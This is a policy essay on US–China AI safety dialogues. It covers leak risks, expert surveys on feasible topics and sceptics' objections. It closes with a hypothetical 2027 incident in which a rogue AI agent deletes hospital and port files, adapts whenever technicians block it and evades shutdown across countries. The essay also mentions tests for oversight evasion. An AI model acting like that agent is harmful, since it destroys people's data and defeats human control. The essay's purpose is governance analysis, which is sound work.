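*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous or dual-use systems. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is when a rival learns how advanced a country's systems are, though that country's government wanted to keep this secret. A participant might disclose this deliberately to build trust, or let it slip while explaining which research her laboratory funds.

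Disclosure could let a rival attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess what its opponent can do. Guest and Williams are less sure whether disclosure would make the two countries race harder to develop AI, because formal models of such races give conflicting results.

RAND explains why even safety research can leak useful knowledge:

- Developers can use the same technique for safety and for other purposes. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology.
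- A test can become training material. A set of problems that measures whether a model can hack could also help teach it to hack.
- Research on how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

A safer system may also encourage people to take more risks with it. RAND compares this risk with the one posed by permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND also says that earlier contact between experts helped cooperation with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered it with China and Pakistan. This supports meeting now, even if the experts can share little.

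Guest and Williams list subjects that they think experts can discuss with a low risk of either kind of leak.

| Theme | Safer subjects |
|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming, and companies' safety frameworks |
| National rules | Lessons from regulation, and which risks each country should handle itself |
| International rules | Red lines, and which institutions or agreements the world needs |
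| Limiting the spread of dangerous AI | Publication norms, joint efforts, and sharing benefits with other countries |
| Safety risks | How accidents or misuse could become catastrophes, and what recent research implies |
| Technical safety | Safe interaction between AI systems, detecting anomalies, and preventing systems from seeking excessive influence |
| Testing | Rules for safety tests, and technical details of tests for the ability to evade oversight |

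The list deals only with leaks caused by the agenda. A spy could still steal the laptop of a participant who discusses only regulation.

Most of these subjects concern rules and procedures, which RAND also considers safer. But Guest and Williams would allow some technical work, while RAND thinks avoiding it may be safer. MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and have governments exchange testing protocols and methods for controlling models. A July 2026 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment proposes leaving the less sensitive subjects to Track II. This reverses a common practice in the cyber talks, where unofficial groups often took up what officials wouldn't discuss. It makes sense for AI because governments can decide in advance what their officials may reveal.

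RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That lead has since shrunk. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came to the best American systems. As the gap narrows, Chinese participants also have more to lose from a careless remark.

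### Which subjects do experts think will work?

In 2026, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue from 1 to 5, once for value in reducing serious risks and once for feasibility, meaning the chance of meaningful progress.

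Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

Four subjects led when Kimmel combined value and feasibility:

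- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussions of nuclear risk.

The combined ranking hides an important disagreement. Among people who had negotiated with China, nuclear risk was the only one of these top-ranked subjects to pass 50 percent for feasibility. The first three subjects also overlap heavily, since all three would cover a terrorist who used an AI model to make a pathogen.

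The former officials may be more pessimistic because they have watched many talks fail. They may also know less about AI, while people who volunteer for AI dialogues presumably tend to believe in them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The group of former officials is also so small that a single rating of 4 instead of 2 would have raised its average for a subject by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals, so another former diplomat doing the same study might have got different results. The study included no comparable group of former Chinese officials, whose view of what Beijing would accept matters at least as much.

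Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, used documents instead. They compared more than 40 policy and corporate texts from the two countries, looked for common ground, and set aside subjects that seemed too sensitive. They then suggested who should discuss what:

- governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep such capabilities from non-state actors;
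- governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing;
- industry groups should include Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them, particularly on establishing where digital content came from;
- Track II groups should discuss new approaches to safety and governance.

This method gives Chinese sources due weight, which Kimmel's survey does not. But published documents show only what governments and companies are willing to say publicly. A ministry may praise reliability in a policy paper but refuse to discuss how it tests its own systems. Kimmel asked directly about this obstacle.

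Both studies favour government talks about non-state actors, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Kimmel took some of the 12 subjects from Siddiqui and colleagues. The clearest difference is that Siddiqui and colleagues also saw promise in ordinary technical standards, while Kimmel's leading subjects all concern weapons or misuse.

### The case against talking

Sceptics object that talks can become a substitute for action. Kimmel summarises their argument that China has little reason to concede anything and may benefit from drawn-out negotiations that change nothing. Either government might also want a dialogue mainly to have something to announce after a summit.

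They also doubt that the two sides mean the same thing. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could refer to protecting users or to protecting China from foreign technology. They point to earlier cyber and trade commitments that China was slow to enforce or did not enforce adequately.

R Street also cites two arms treaties as warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years designing their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing that limits American AI development. The Soviet example counts a little less against treaties than it seems to, because Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

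MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks should be an exchange of information, in which neither country makes its safety measures depend on the other's. Neither can then gain an advantage by breaking a bargain. This answers R Street's main worry, but it leaves out measures that need both countries, such as an incident channel, which is useless if only one side responds.

The objection about stalling is weaker on the evidence so far. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the November summit, so the AI dialogue evidently did not stop it from acting. Different definitions are a problem, but experts can discover the differences by talking, as the Brookings–Tsinghua teams did with their glossary.

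Former officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) argue that talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it describes the kind of disclosure that Guest and Williams warn about. Chinese participants who hear it will probably become more guarded.

Sceptics and supporters of dialogue agree more than their rhetoric suggests. R Street, though sceptical, favours crisis channels and discussions of shared concerns. The harder disagreement is over what should follow if those discussions go well.

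### A hypothetical incident

In a hypothetical incident in 2027, software begins deleting files at a port and two hospitals in Malaysia. It changes its methods whenever technicians block it, and they soon realise it is an AI agent. It runs on rented servers in several countries, including the United States and China. Someone has built it from an openly published Chinese model, and it sends its harder problems to an American company's model through stolen accounts. It could be the work of a criminal, a careless researcher or an intelligence service.

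#### If officials treat it like a botnet

Malaysia's emergency response team contacts the US and Chinese governments. An American duty officer sends her Chinese counterpart the form they have used every week for months. It lists the servers' addresses, what the agent does and what has slowed it down, but has no space to say who is responsible.

The Chinese officer has the servers in China disconnected and asks the model's developer whether its engineers recognise the changes. The American company closes the stolen accounts and saves its logs. By the following evening, the agent has lost most of its computers and the hospitals are restoring their records, but nobody knows who released the agent.

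This depends on both companies answering quickly and on permission to cooperate before anyone knows the cause. Elmgren and Koh would keep clear state attacks out of their channel, but on the first morning nobody can tell whether the incident is a state attack. The duty officers would need instructions to treat the agent as a shared problem until they had good evidence that it wasn't.

#### If the accusations come first

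If nobody has rehearsed, an American senator might call the agent a Chinese weapon because it uses a Chinese model. The Chinese government might reply that an American system was advising the agent, and each government might demand the other's logs.

The Chinese developer fears that anything it releases could lead to sanctions, and Beijing orders its engineers not to speak to foreigners without approval. The American company worries about lawsuits and says as little as possible. The American researchers who know the Chinese model best have worked with its developer, so Congress asks for their emails. A month later, a hosting company deletes its records on schedule. When an international panel finally reports, it can't determine whether the cause was a crime, an accident or an attack, and copies of the agent are still appearing.

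The botnet approach would be much harder to maintain if a patient died. The email contact point handled counterfeit websites, which no president had to explain publicly. Even if the two sides cooperated well on the first night, accusations could displace that cooperation within days.

An earlier agreement to preserve logs would then be especially valuable. The governments could also have agreed, as countries do in aviation, that Malaysia would lead the investigation because the damage happened there. The American and Chinese companies could then give their evidence to Malaysian investigators, so neither government would have to hand it directly to the other.
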